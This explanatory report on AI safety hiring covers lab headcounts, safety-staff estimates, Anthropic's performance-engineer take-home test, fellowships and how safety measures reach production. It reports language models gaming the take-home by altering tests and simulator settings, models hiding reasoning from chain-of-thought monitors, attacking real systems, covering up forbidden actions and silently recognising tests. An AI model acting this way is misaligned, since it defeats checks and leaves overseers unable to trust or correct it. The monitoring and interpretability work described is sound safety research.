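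### How many people work at the labs

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The number comes from the registration filing that a US company must submit before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024, so its workforce doubled about every eight and a half months on average.

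*Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026), another article on the filing, puts the average cost of an employee at $106,920 a month in the third quarter. Dividing the $1.7 billion by three months and then by that average gives 5,300 people. The match is so close that Kabir probably started from the same headcount. The article therefore confirms what the filing contains but isn't a separate count.

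The OpenAI figures are less certain, because the *Financial Times* attributed them to two unnamed people and the 8,000 is a planned headcount. If OpenAI had grown steadily towards that target, it would have had nearly 7,000 employees by the end of September, which would make it larger than Anthropic.

None of these totals separates research engineers from salespeople, lawyers or recruiters. Epoch's percentages allow a rough estimate for Anthropic. Research made up 12% of its openings in March, and the same share of its staff would be about 640 people. That figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because Anthropic had only recently started to advertise so many sales jobs, and the people it hired earlier probably include a larger proportion of researchers.

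Anthropic's growth matters more for the number of researchers it employs than any plausible change in their share of its staff. Even if that share had halved since the end of 2024, the company would still have 2.8 times as many researchers as it did then. It could therefore be hiring many safety engineers even as they become a smaller part of the company.

### How many people work on safety

The labs' headcounts include all employees, and outside estimates of safety staff usually cover the whole field. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time workers count as one) were working on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in his 2022 estimate. He estimated that another 500 FTEs were in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, compared with 100 in 2022.

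He listed every technical safety organisation he knew of, 70 in total, of which 67 were still active. For each one he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and its research, then made "an intuitive guess" at the number of FTEs. For the big labs he also looked at research agendas, and he counted teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. His estimates for the active organisations added up to 604 FTEs.

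This gave 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, together only 14% of the total. The largest organisation on the list is the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50, and a single research group at Cambridge University has 15, the same number as OpenAI.

Several readers thought the lab figures were too low. One was surprised by the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. McAleese agreed that he might be underestimating labs that had grown so fast. He also said that his method had a more basic weakness, because it would miss employees who work on safety only some of the time, and a lab could have many of them. The non-technical list is also incomplete, with ten governance staff each at OpenAI and DeepMind but no entry for Anthropic.

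Even if the lab figures are wrong, the total for the field may still be roughly right, since doubling all three labs' figures would raise it only from 604 to 689. The undercount matters much more for estimating how many safety researchers a particular lab has, or what proportion of the field works inside labs. Doubling the figures would raise the three labs' share of the field from about a seventh to about a quarter.

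Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept going up. McAleese had once thought that fewer than 50 people worked on technical safety in 2016, but his new data put the number above 100. The reader suggested that McAleese keeps finding people who have been in the field for years, so the true number for 2025 is probably 50% to 100% higher than his estimate, or 900 to 1,200 FTEs.

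McAleese said he revised the figures partly because he had added more organisations, which supports the reader's point. But he had also changed how he filled in past years. In 2022, he assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its present size. In 2025, he used each organisation's present size for every year since its founding, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. This raises the early figures even if he found no new researchers, so the reader's range may be too high.

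The same change makes it hard to say how fast the field has grown, because the doubling from 300 to 600 compares two different lists. In the new list, the organisations active in 2022 add up to 386 FTEs, which implies 56% growth to the 2025 total of 604. But 386 is probably too high, because it includes 40 safety researchers at Anthropic only a year after the company started. If the 2025 total is about right, the field probably grew by between 56% and 100% over those three years.

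McAleese also fitted a curve to the data and estimated that technical safety staff had grown 21% a year since 2010. One reader compared this with 30% to 40% a year for capabilities researchers and concluded that safety was growing a bit more slowly. That could be true, but if the estimates for the early years are too high, later growth looks slower than it was. A reliable comparison would need better historical data on both groups.

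Even a better history wouldn't settle whom to count. Anthropic's alignment team often works with its Interpretability, Fine-Tuning and Frontier Red Team groups. Fine-tuning is a form of post-training, and a red team attacks a model to find dangerous abilities or weaknesses. If a fine-tuning engineer spends a month putting an alignment method into Claude, that month would be included in a count by task but not in a count by team. The Anthropic engineer who builds detectors for reward hacks is also hard to classify, because reward hacks are both a safety problem and a product flaw.

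The word "safety" covers different jobs in different counts. The newsletter's writer put alignment and interpretability under research, and used the safety category for AI safety, trust and safety (which usually deals with abuse of a product) and security engineering. That safety figure would therefore include an engineer who protects the company's network but not an alignment researcher. McAleese set out to count people who advance technical safety research, and included interpretability teams.

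The choice of counting rule can double the total. An imaginary lab might have 40 full-time safety researchers, 100 post-training engineers who each spend a fifth of their time on safety, and 30 security engineers. By McAleese's rule it has 40 safety staff. Counting the post-training engineers' time brings the total to 60 FTEs, and adding the security engineers brings it to 90. All of these figures are truthful, so a lab that wanted to look careful could report 90 while a critic cited 40.

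Dividing an estimate of safety staff by a lab's total headcount is risky for the same reason. Dividing the 4,500 employees OpenAI reportedly had in March 2026 by McAleese's estimate of 15 safety researchers gives one for every 300 employees. But the two numbers come from different years, and the 15 leaves out anyone who puts safety measures into products as part of another job. The ratio is even less certain for Anthropic because the company has grown so quickly. Forty people would have been about 4% of its staff at the end of 2024 but less than 1% in September 2026, and its safety teams have presumably grown since McAleese counted them.

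## How candidates are tested and recruited

Labs assess candidates through coding tests, interviews, references and months of paid trial research, but they publish few details. The best-documented example is a test that Anthropic wrote for performance engineers, who make its models run faster.

### Anthropic's take-home test

Tristan Hume, a lead on Anthropic's performance team, designed a take-home test for performance engineers, which candidates do alone on their own computers. He describes its history in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026). In November 2023, Anthropic was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus on several new clusters and didn't have enough performance engineers. Hume asked on Twitter for people to email the company, and more promising candidates replied than it could interview. He then spent two weeks writing the test to screen them.

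He wanted the test to resemble the job, produce a wide spread of scores and not depend on one clever insight. Candidates had four hours, which is short for an engineering task but far longer than a 50-minute interview. They could also use AI tools, although Anthropic normally asks candidates not to use them in take-home tests.

The task is to speed up a program for an imaginary chip, which Hume simulated in Python and modelled loosely on the TPU, Google's AI chip. The score is the number of clock cycles (the chip's basic time steps) the program takes, so lower is better. The program moves a batch of numbers down a binary tree, in which each point has two branches. Mintlify's *Original performance takehome* explains that the program scrambles each number with a fixed formula, or hash, and goes left or right depending on whether the result is odd or even. The task doesn't involve neural networks.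 Most performance engineers had never worked on them, and Hume thought they could learn that part on the job.

The starting program does one operation at a time, but the chip can do many. Some instructions perform the same arithmetic on several numbers at once. The chip also has separate units for arithmetic, loading and storing, which can all work in the same cycle if the engineer packs their instructions together. Suppose a program has to load 80 numbers and add one to each. At one operation per cycle, this takes 160 cycles. If each instruction handles eight numbers, it takes 20, and if the chip also loads each group while adding to the previous one, it takes 11. Hume's task is much harder, because the part of the tree to load next depends on the result of the hash.

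About 1,000 candidates took the test over the next year and a half, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic. They make up most of the performance team. Several of the strongest came straight from an undergraduate degree, with little on their CVs that would have persuaded the company to hire them.

### How Claude overtook the applicants

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried an early version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost every human result within the four-hour limit.

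Hume fixed this by finding the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and starting version two of the test from there. The new starting program took 18,532 cycles, about an eighth of the slowest version's total, according to the notes published with the test (Anthropic, 2026). He also gave the chip new features and put more weight on clever ideas than on debugging or writing a lot of code. For reasons unrelated to Claude, the test was also cut from four hours to two. Candidates had trouble finding a free four-hour block, which was delaying hiring by weeks.

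Version two lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped because it had concluded that the chip's memory speed made further progress impossible. Most people reach the same conclusion. When Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found a way around the problem, and within two hours it matched the best score any person had managed in that time, set by someone who relied heavily on Claude 4. Hume's hint makes the comparison slightly unfair, but Opus 4.5 also beat the human record within two hours in Anthropic's own testing system, which gives a model more computing power.

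| Program or model | Conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest starting program | Used in the public release | 147,734 |
| Version two's starting program | Used from 2025 | 18,532 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in Anthropic's system | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Casual session, about equal to the best human in two hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours in Anthropic's system | 1,579 |
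| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in Anthropic's system | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved system | 1,363 |
| Claude Fable 5 | One four-hour run | 999 |

The Fable 5 result is newer than Hume's article and comes from a community leaderboard, which the investment firm Paradigm describes in *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*. It is based on a single run and might not repeat exactly. In January 2026, the best human solution with unlimited time was still well ahead of anything Claude had produced. Anthropic won't disclose the score of that human solution, so outsiders can't tell whether Fable 5 has passed it.

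Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. He didn't want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI at work. Others suggested requiring candidates to beat Claude by a wide margin. But people spend about half of the two hours reading the problem, so a candidate trying to steer Claude would always be behind, and the best strategy might be to let Claude work and watch.

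Hume first tried basing a replacement on one of the hardest optimisations he had done at Anthropic, rearranging data on a TPU. Opus 4.5 solved it when given more time to think. Hume realised that engineers had struggled with the same problem on many kinds of chip, so Claude's training data probably included plenty of examples.

Version three therefore uses puzzles that hardly anyone has seen. Hume based them on the games of Zachtronics, a studio whose players program small, unusual machines with very few instructions. Candidates have to write the shortest program that works. Hume left out debugging tools so that candidates have to decide whether building some is worth the time. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried on it, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than Hume could still beat the model. He regretted that the new test looks less like the job, but wrote that a realistic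 test may no longer be practical.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published anything about a fourth version or about how newer models do on the puzzles. Claude has improved a great deal since January, so version three may now be obsolete, like the first two.

### What a coding test can measure

Most of the evidence that Hume's test picks good engineers is his own account of the people it picked. The top scorer among those who answered the Twitter post started work in February 2024 and soon found a way round a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. That is encouraging, but Anthropic can't see how well the people it rejected would have done. For version three, Hume reports that scores match the quality of candidates' past work, which is a weaker check because an employer can already see past work on a CV.

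The test measures how well someone can make a small, clearly defined program run faster. It doesn't cover difficult debugging, designing large systems or checking that a system is correct. Hume says these skills are now much of the job and are hard to test objectively in a short time. The test also leaves out teamwork, choosing research questions and knowledge of safety.

A low cycle count can also come from cheating. On the first day after Anthropic released the old test, every solution it received under 1,300 cycles was invalid, because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. In one kind of cheat, the model "fixed" a setting that limited the simulator to one processor core, which let it use several, and reported the speed-up. The people who sent in these solutions had missed the same kind of reward hack that engineers have to catch in training.

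MATS, a non-profit programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, has better data on a more ordinary coding test, a timed assessment from the company CodeSignal that many of its applicants took. Some labs have also used CodeSignal. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* is by an applicant who had recently taken its assessment for a job application at Anthropic.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compared applicants' CodeSignal scores with admission decisions and mentors' later ratings in three successive cohorts. The scores predicted admission fairly well. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. But among those admitted, the scores had almost no relation to the mentors' ratings. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation.

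MATS took this as a strong reason to drop the test or give it less weight. That may be right for MATS, but the result is weaker evidence about engineering jobs. Mentors rated only the people who got in, most of whom presumably had good scores, and a useful test can look useless in a group like that. Height, for example, matters a lot for getting onto a professional basketball team but is a poor guide to who plays best on it. The ratings also didn't measure engineering directly. They covered research execution, skill in the subject, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

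Other information in the applications did only somewhat better. MATS (2026) found that everything it could measure about applicants, taken together, explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. An employer that relies on written applications will therefore reject many strong candidates and accept many weak ones.

### Two studies of what employers want

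MATS has also interviewed employers about whom they want to hire. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (a username), Jones and colleagues conducted 31 interviews of 30 to 120 minutes each with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, policy experts and others. The interviewees are anonymous and the write-up merges their views into a rough consensus, so readers can't tell which opinions came from frontier labs.

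The study sorted people into three archetypes. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda. Connectors link theory to experiments and create new agendas. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects. Lab safety teams had a long backlog of experiments, so they mostly wanted experienced Iterators. They also required very strong software skills, since many developers would get lost in a codebase as large as a lab's. Organisations of 10 to 30 people wanted Amplifiers most, and few employers of any size were looking for Connectors.

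A member of Anthropic's interpretability team commented that management was the team's most important opening, and that the study undervalued research engineers. The commenter wrote that *Scaling Monosemanticity*, one of the team's best-known papers, would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without them. One of the study's authors replied that research engineers were mostly a kind of Iterator, and that one manager makes room for five to ten more of them. A team could therefore need more Iterators than managers and still find one manager more valuable than any single Iterator.

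Another reader compared asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The reader argued that most small safety organisations form around one Connector's ideas, so the people who might need another Connector haven't founded anything yet. This criticism is fair, and it means the study's findings apply only to jobs in organisations that already exist.

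John Teichman did the follow-up for MATS in the last three months of 2025. He conducted all 23 interviews, with hiring managers, research leads and funders, and wrote the report. MATS chose the organisations to cover a range of labs, non-profits, companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Teichman describes the report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and he doesn't say how many interviewees held each view.

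Employers still wanted Iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine experiments.

### The shortage of supervisors

Teichman's main finding is that safety organisations can't take on many junior people because they have too few senior ones. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls. More money doesn't solve this quickly, because experienced researchers are scarce and a team that grows too fast overwhelms the ones it has. Organisations therefore look for people who can contribute right away with little supervision, who are usually already senior.

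A bad hire is especially harmful because it uses up supervision that the team can't spare. Employers want strong evidence that a candidate can work independently, and they don't get it from a degree, an interview or even a paper, since a supervisor may have contributed much of the work. They most trust their own experience of working with the candidate, followed by the word of a colleague whose judgement they know. Ordinary academic references count for little. One complaint in the report is that "every professor says their students are brilliant".

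The shortage probably sustains itself. Juniors become supervisors by working under supervision, so a field that can't take them on will have fewer senior people later.

One person's synthesis of 23 interviews is limited evidence for these claims, and MATS has an interest in the conclusion because it trains juniors and vouches for them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from spring 2026, also says that senior researchers are scarce, but it relies partly on Teichman's report. The Anthropic interpretability team gave better evidence in April 2024, when it wrote that a lack of managers was likely to limit its growth.

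High standards may also have other causes. Some larger organisations told Teichman that they had room for more people but that internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. An employer with hundreds of good applicants for each job will also be choosy, however many supervisors it has. Researchers could separate these causes by checking whether teams that gain a manager then hire more juniors.

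Employers may also trust references too much. In MATS's admissions data, references from people at AI safety organisations were more strongly linked to selection than any other type. They were only modestly linked to mentors' later ratings, and most of that link disappeared once the analysis accounted for other information. As with the coding test, the ratings cover only people who were admitted. The analysis also doesn't test employers' own experience of working with a candidate, which is the evidence they value most.

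Some of the people Teichman interviewed wanted longer trials, because three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. Others wanted trials of only four weeks, which would produce less research but let them try out four or five times as many people.

### Applications, contests and internal transfers

Ordinary applicants send in a CV, then take tests and have interviews, which may now include Hume's puzzles. Some labs also recruit through public contests. Anthropic invited anyone whose solution to the old take-home ran in fewer than 1,487 cycles to email their code, ideally with a CV, though it warned that newer models might raise the threshold.

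OpenAI's 2026 contest, Parameter Golf, was closer to research. Entrants had to build the best language model they could in 16 megabytes, including the training code, with at most ten minutes of training on eight GPUs. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 1,000 participants and 2,000 submissions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt*, the company planned to interview some top performers and hire a small group of junior researchers. A contest like this is open to people with no contacts in the field, but it mostly favours those who can work unpaid in their spare time.

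Teichman found that labs rely heavily on internal transfers to fill jobs that put safety measures into products, because existing engineers already know the company's systems and standards. An engineer who wants such a job may therefore do better to join the lab in another role first. The labs don't seem to publish how many people transfer, so this route is the hardest for outsiders to judge.

### Fellowships and residencies

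Fellowships let employers observe a candidate for longer than an interview allows. A fellow spends several months on a research project under a mentor, who often works at a lab, and the mentor can then recommend or hire them. MATS published its latest terms in August 2026, for a cohort that starts in January 2027. The Anthropic Fellows programme began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and now runs several cohorts a year. *Anthropic Fellows Program*, from the University of Chicago, states the programme's stipend.

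OpenAI has two programmes, the Residency and the Safety Fellowship. The Residency takes people from fields such as physics and neuroscience into OpenAI's research teams, not specifically into safety. Lazarus's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025) covers its intake and results, and OpenAI's *Residency 2026* (2025) gives the pay. The Safety Fellowship, which OpenAI (2026) announced in April, is a pilot for outside researchers. Particle's *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* gives the stipend, which OpenAI's announcement omits.

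| Programme | Length | Pay | Intake | Later jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | 126 offers in summer 2026 | 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Over 200 since early 2025 | Over 35% joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety |
| OpenAI Residency | 6 months | $18,300 a month, plus equity | About 30 a year (2025) | Nearly all who performed well got an offer (2025) |
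| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | $3,850 a week | Not published | None yet, as it runs until February 2027 |

Over a full year, the Anthropic stipend would come to about $200,000 and the OpenAI Residency to about $220,000. MATS would come to $77,000, plus free housing and meals. Even the Residency pays much less than the $340,000 starting salary for an engineer on Anthropic's Discovery team.

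The figures for later jobs measure different things. MATS counts alumni who work anywhere in the field, while Anthropic counts only those it hired and says many more joined other organisations. OpenAI's figure leaves out residents who didn't perform well, and nobody has published how many there were. Its 2026 posting was also more cautious than its programme manager had been in 2025, saying only that "some Residents may be considered" for full-time jobs.

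It is also hard to tell how much the programmes changed anyone's prospects. In their 2024 study, yams and colleagues acknowledged that ten weeks is too short to train a researcher from scratch, and that MATS does better by choosing people who are "90 percent of the way there". Many of those people might have found safety jobs anyway. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Only 123 alumni replied, probably the more successful ones, but their answers suggest that a fellowship is useful both as training and as proof of ability.

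### Who gets in and who doesn't

These routes have helped some people without the usual credentials. Neither the Anthropic Fellows programme nor the OpenAI Residency requires a degree in machine learning, and Hume's test got new graduates into jobs that normally go to experienced engineers. MATS, whose fellows mostly work in Berkeley or London, helps foreign applicants with US visas.

Getting into a fellowship has become very difficult. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 126 offers to 2,203 applicants in summer 2026, a rate of 5.7%. Language-model screening removed about 10% of the applicants, and language-model scoring then cut the remaining 1,991 to 804. Mentors ranked 189 of these, and a third of the 189 ended up on a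 waiting list.

For the empirical track, which most applicants chose, that score gave 50% of the weight to research skills, 17.5% to machine-learning engineering and only 10.5% to software engineering. Research far from the mentors' subjects was marked down by up to 40%. An excellent software engineer who had never done research would have struggled to get through, although labs say they need such people. That engineer would probably do better to apply to a lab directly, or to the machine-learning systems track that USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists for Anthropic's next cohort.

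Applicants who get fellowships face the shortage of supervisors when they finish. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete technical fellowships in 2026. McAleese estimated that the whole field had only about 600 full-time technical jobs in 2025. Even if he missed half of them, the field would have to grow very fast to employ most of these fellows. Fellows with well-known mentors have an advantage, since a reference counts for more when the employer knows who wrote it.

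The MATS Residency, which opened for applications in August 2026, supports up to 30 experienced researchers a year, each for 6 to 24 months. One of its tracks suits engineers whose work is really research but who don't fit an academic career. The residency might eventually produce more supervisors, but it doesn't take people who are new to research.

Some applicants are also rejected by chance. Reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that similar programmes can use different criteria, so an applicant rejected by one might suit another. Yet many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. The review suggests that programmes share the names of strong applicants they turned down, with the applicants' permission, and let them skip the first round at other programmes.

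## How engineers contribute to safety research and to safer products

Most fellowships prepare people for safety research, which finds or tests safety measures, but labs also need engineers to put known measures into the models that customers use. For example, a researcher might train a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to recognise requests for help with biological weapons, and then test how many it catches and how easily people can fool it. Implementation starts when the lab decides to use the classifier. Engineers then have to run it on every request without slowing the answers much, stop it from blocking biology students, and repair it when it breaks.

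In its late-2025 interviews with employers, MATS found that frontier labs treat research and implementation as distinct jobs. Researchers explore and test ideas, and implementers turn those ideas into production systems, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. According to MATS, nobody can study implementation work outside a frontier lab, and it takes senior software skills that usually come from years in industry. Because labs fill implementation jobs largely through internal transfers, fellows from outside have a better chance at research jobs, especially if they know a subject such as language model evaluation.

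*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a Mitigations team at Google DeepMind, separate from the teams for interpretability and other research. The team's work includes training models to refuse harmful requests, making them harder to jailbreak and banning accounts. The company asks for more years of experience in its mitigations job posting than in its AGI safety posting.

Anthropic separates research from implementation less sharply. In its *Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning*, a single job covers inventing new training techniques, testing them and working with other teams to "integrate alignment improvements into production models". An engineer in that job could do research one month and implementation the next, so the distinction is still useful there, but more for classifying tasks than for classifying people.

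### How a shuffling problem held up research

Anthropic's interpretability team used sparse autoencoders to find features, which are combinations of a model's artificial neurons that correspond to concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns from another model's activations, the numbers that model computes as it processes text. The team published results from a small model in October 2023. By May 2024 it had applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, which was several orders of magnitude larger, and found tens of millions of features.

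The autoencoders needed shuffled training data, because otherwise they could learn patterns that came from the order of the data rather than from the model. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) explains how this simple requirement became a serious problem.

At first, the data fitted on one GPU and shuffling was trivial. When the data outgrew the memory, the team chose a method it could write quickly. It split the work into many jobs, each of which read the entire dataset to pick out the items for its part of the shuffled output. This took hours, and later days. By the time of the October 2023 paper, the team had 100 billion data points of one kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes.

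If each job can hold 100 gigabytes in memory, shuffling 100 terabytes this way takes 1,000 jobs. Each job reads all 100 terabytes and keeps a thousandth of the data, so together the jobs read 100,000 terabytes.

The team found a better approach in a blog post and extended it to work in several passes. In a pass, each job reads a different 100 gigabytes, shuffles it in memory and splits it into 100 one-gigabyte files. The first files from all the jobs together contain the first hundredth of the final order, the second files contain the second hundredth, and so on. Each hundredth still needs shuffling, but it can be shuffled separately and is 100 times smaller than the original data.

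With 100 terabytes, the first pass leaves 100 groups of one terabyte. The second pass divides each group into 100 groups of ten gigabytes, which fit in memory, so a third pass can finish the work. The three passes read 300 terabytes, about a three-hundredth of what the old method would read with the same memory.

Each extra pass lets the team shuffle 100 times as much data. One pass handles 100 gigabytes, two handle 10 terabytes, three handle 1 petabyte (1,000 terabytes) and four handle 100 petabytes. In general, *p* passes can shuffle 100^*p* gigabytes.

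This wasn't new computer science, and Anthropic acknowledged that better methods and faster programs existed, but the team had been waiting on it to continue the research. Starting with the cruder method was reasonable because the team didn't yet know whether sparse autoencoders would work. Many research ideas fail, so the team put more effort into infrastructure only when the results justified it. An engineer deciding when to replace a quick fix needs to know how promising the research is and how soon the system will break. Anthropic called research and engineering "inseparable", and team members often switched between them.

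The team had a similar problem when it built a browser for the features. For each of millions of features, it wanted to show text from a 100-million-token dataset that activated the feature to different degrees. The examples for any one feature were scattered across the dataset, so a job handling a group of features could not easily read only the data it needed. The engineers added a step where each job read one slice of the data and saved the relevant activations for each group of features in a separate file. As with the shuffle, most of the gain came from rearranging the data before calculating.

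Anthropic wrote this account to recruit engineers. The team had 18 members and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers, so it had a reason to describe engineering as a major bottleneck. The details are more convincing than that general claim because they show researchers who had an idea and data but had to wait days for the data to be shuffled.

### What the interpretability team works on now

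The team's priorities have since changed. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also has new research that describes how models think at several levels of detail.

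One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes as it works through a problem. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads the model's activations might catch something that never appears in the text.

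Another reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" and which details of the situation influenced its decision. The team has put significant effort into these investigations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary language. It uses two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the pair together and rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Nothing in the training directly rewards a description for being true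 or readable, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some cases, the results suggested that the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods, which is important because the method can produce plausible but false descriptions.

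Anthropic now bases some of the monitors it runs in production on tools of this kind, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. This changes what the team needs from its engineers. The shuffle ran on stored data, so if a job failed, someone could restart it. A monitor has to keep up with a model in use, and its mistakes create work for other people. Suppose a model does a million tasks a day and misbehaves in ten of them. A monitor that catches all ten but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other tasks will produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, so about 99% of its alerts will be wrong. Any team that watches for rare events at this scale has the same difficulty.

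Investigations probably need another kind of engineering. Engineers have to save enough about each incident to recreate it, then run the model repeatedly while changing one detail at a time. This is more like building an evaluation than shuffling 100 terabytes of data, although training two copies of a frontier model with reinforcement learning still takes a lot of large-scale engineering.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards solving safety problems directly. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its chain of thought, and designing new ones only when those have failed. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda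 gave an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering (adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations as it runs) worked better than more complex methods. Simple methods like this are also easier for an engineer to put into production and maintain.

Some people think this pragmatism has a hidden downside. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if teams judge interpretability by whether it beats methods that ignore the model's internals, work that passes this test will crowd out work that produces understanding. The essay also criticises the natural-language tool because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description. If this is right, the labs are getting usable monitors now but will have fewer new ideas later. It is too early to tell, because Anthropic's change is recent and its useful results are supposed to arrive over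 the next year and a half.

### Why safety changes are hard to land

Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind, thinks implementation has become harder than finding ideas. He explained his view in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin recorded on 4 December 2025.

The company has to produce a single set of weights (parameters) for Gemini, its main model, and run it on a single system. Those weights have to satisfy many requirements at once. The model should follow instructions, behave safely, speak many languages and have a design that lets it answer quickly. Shah guessed that there are "probably 100 such things". A change meant to improve one of them, such as safety, can unexpectedly affect others.

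Small risks add up quickly. As an invented example, suppose that a safety change has a 2% chance of harming each of 100 constraints, and that the risks are independent. The chance that it harms none of them is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance that it harms at least one is about 87%. On average, it would harm two. For a 90% chance of harming none, the risk to each constraint would have to be only about 0.1%.

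The risks aren't actually independent. A change that makes the model worse at mathematics may well make it worse at physics too, and if all 100 constraints always failed together, the chance of any regression would be only 2%. The chance for a real change could be almost anything, and Google DeepMind hasn't published a figure. But the calculation helps explain why a team confident in a safety measure may still spend months getting it into the model.

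Engineers probably spend much of that time on measurement. They have to test the model before and after the change, then work out which differences are real. If each of 100 tests gives a false alarm 5% of the time, a harmless change will still appear to damage about five things. Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiment showed that the machines a test runs on can by themselves shift its score by several points. Testing several changes together saves computing power, but if the result is worse, someone has to find out which change was responsible.

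Because of all this, Shah said, Google DeepMind could do many things to improve safety but only a few at a time. Over the previous year or two, his team had come to need more people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it", and fewer who want to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. Landing a change means getting it into the shared system and having it stay there. This shift meant more emphasis on software engineering relative to machine-learning research.

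Shah still wanted people with research taste and machine-learning skills, because an engineer who only knew how to merge code could add a useless safety measure. The team needs good evaluations to know whether a measure works, and it has to avoid tuning the measure so closely to the tests that it fails elsewhere.

Safety problems can also delay changes made by engineers outside the safety teams. Shah said the company tests every model before launch to see whether it will do things such as help write a suicide note or incite violence, and won't launch it if the results are bad enough. An engineer on a capabilities team who improves Gemini's coding might therefore have to do safety-relevant work too, by fixing a safety regression that the improvement caused.

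### Filters outside the model

A lab can avoid some of these problems by leaving the weights alone and putting a filter around the model. The filter checks what users ask or what the model answers, and blocks whatever it identifies as dangerous. Shah said that most of Google DeepMind's tools for reacting to safety problems after release work outside the model, because the weights are the most constrained part of the product. Engineers can aim a filter at particular prompts or problems and update it much more easily than the weights. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, the team manages risk both through the models themselves and through "the safety structures we build around them".

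| | Change inside the model | Filter outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Train the model to refuse requests for help with weapons | Use a classifier to block those requests |
| Main side effects | Can upset any other behaviour that depends on the weights | Can block legitimate requests, and adds cost or delay to each answer |
| Speed of change | Slow, because the new weights need testing against every constraint | Faster, because the weights stay the same |
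| What it can address | How the model tends to behave in general | Problems that the filter can recognise |

Shah warned that filters can't solve everything. A classifier can block poison recipes fairly well, but it would have trouble catching subtly dishonest advice, since each answer might look fine. Fixing that probably means changing how the lab trains the model.

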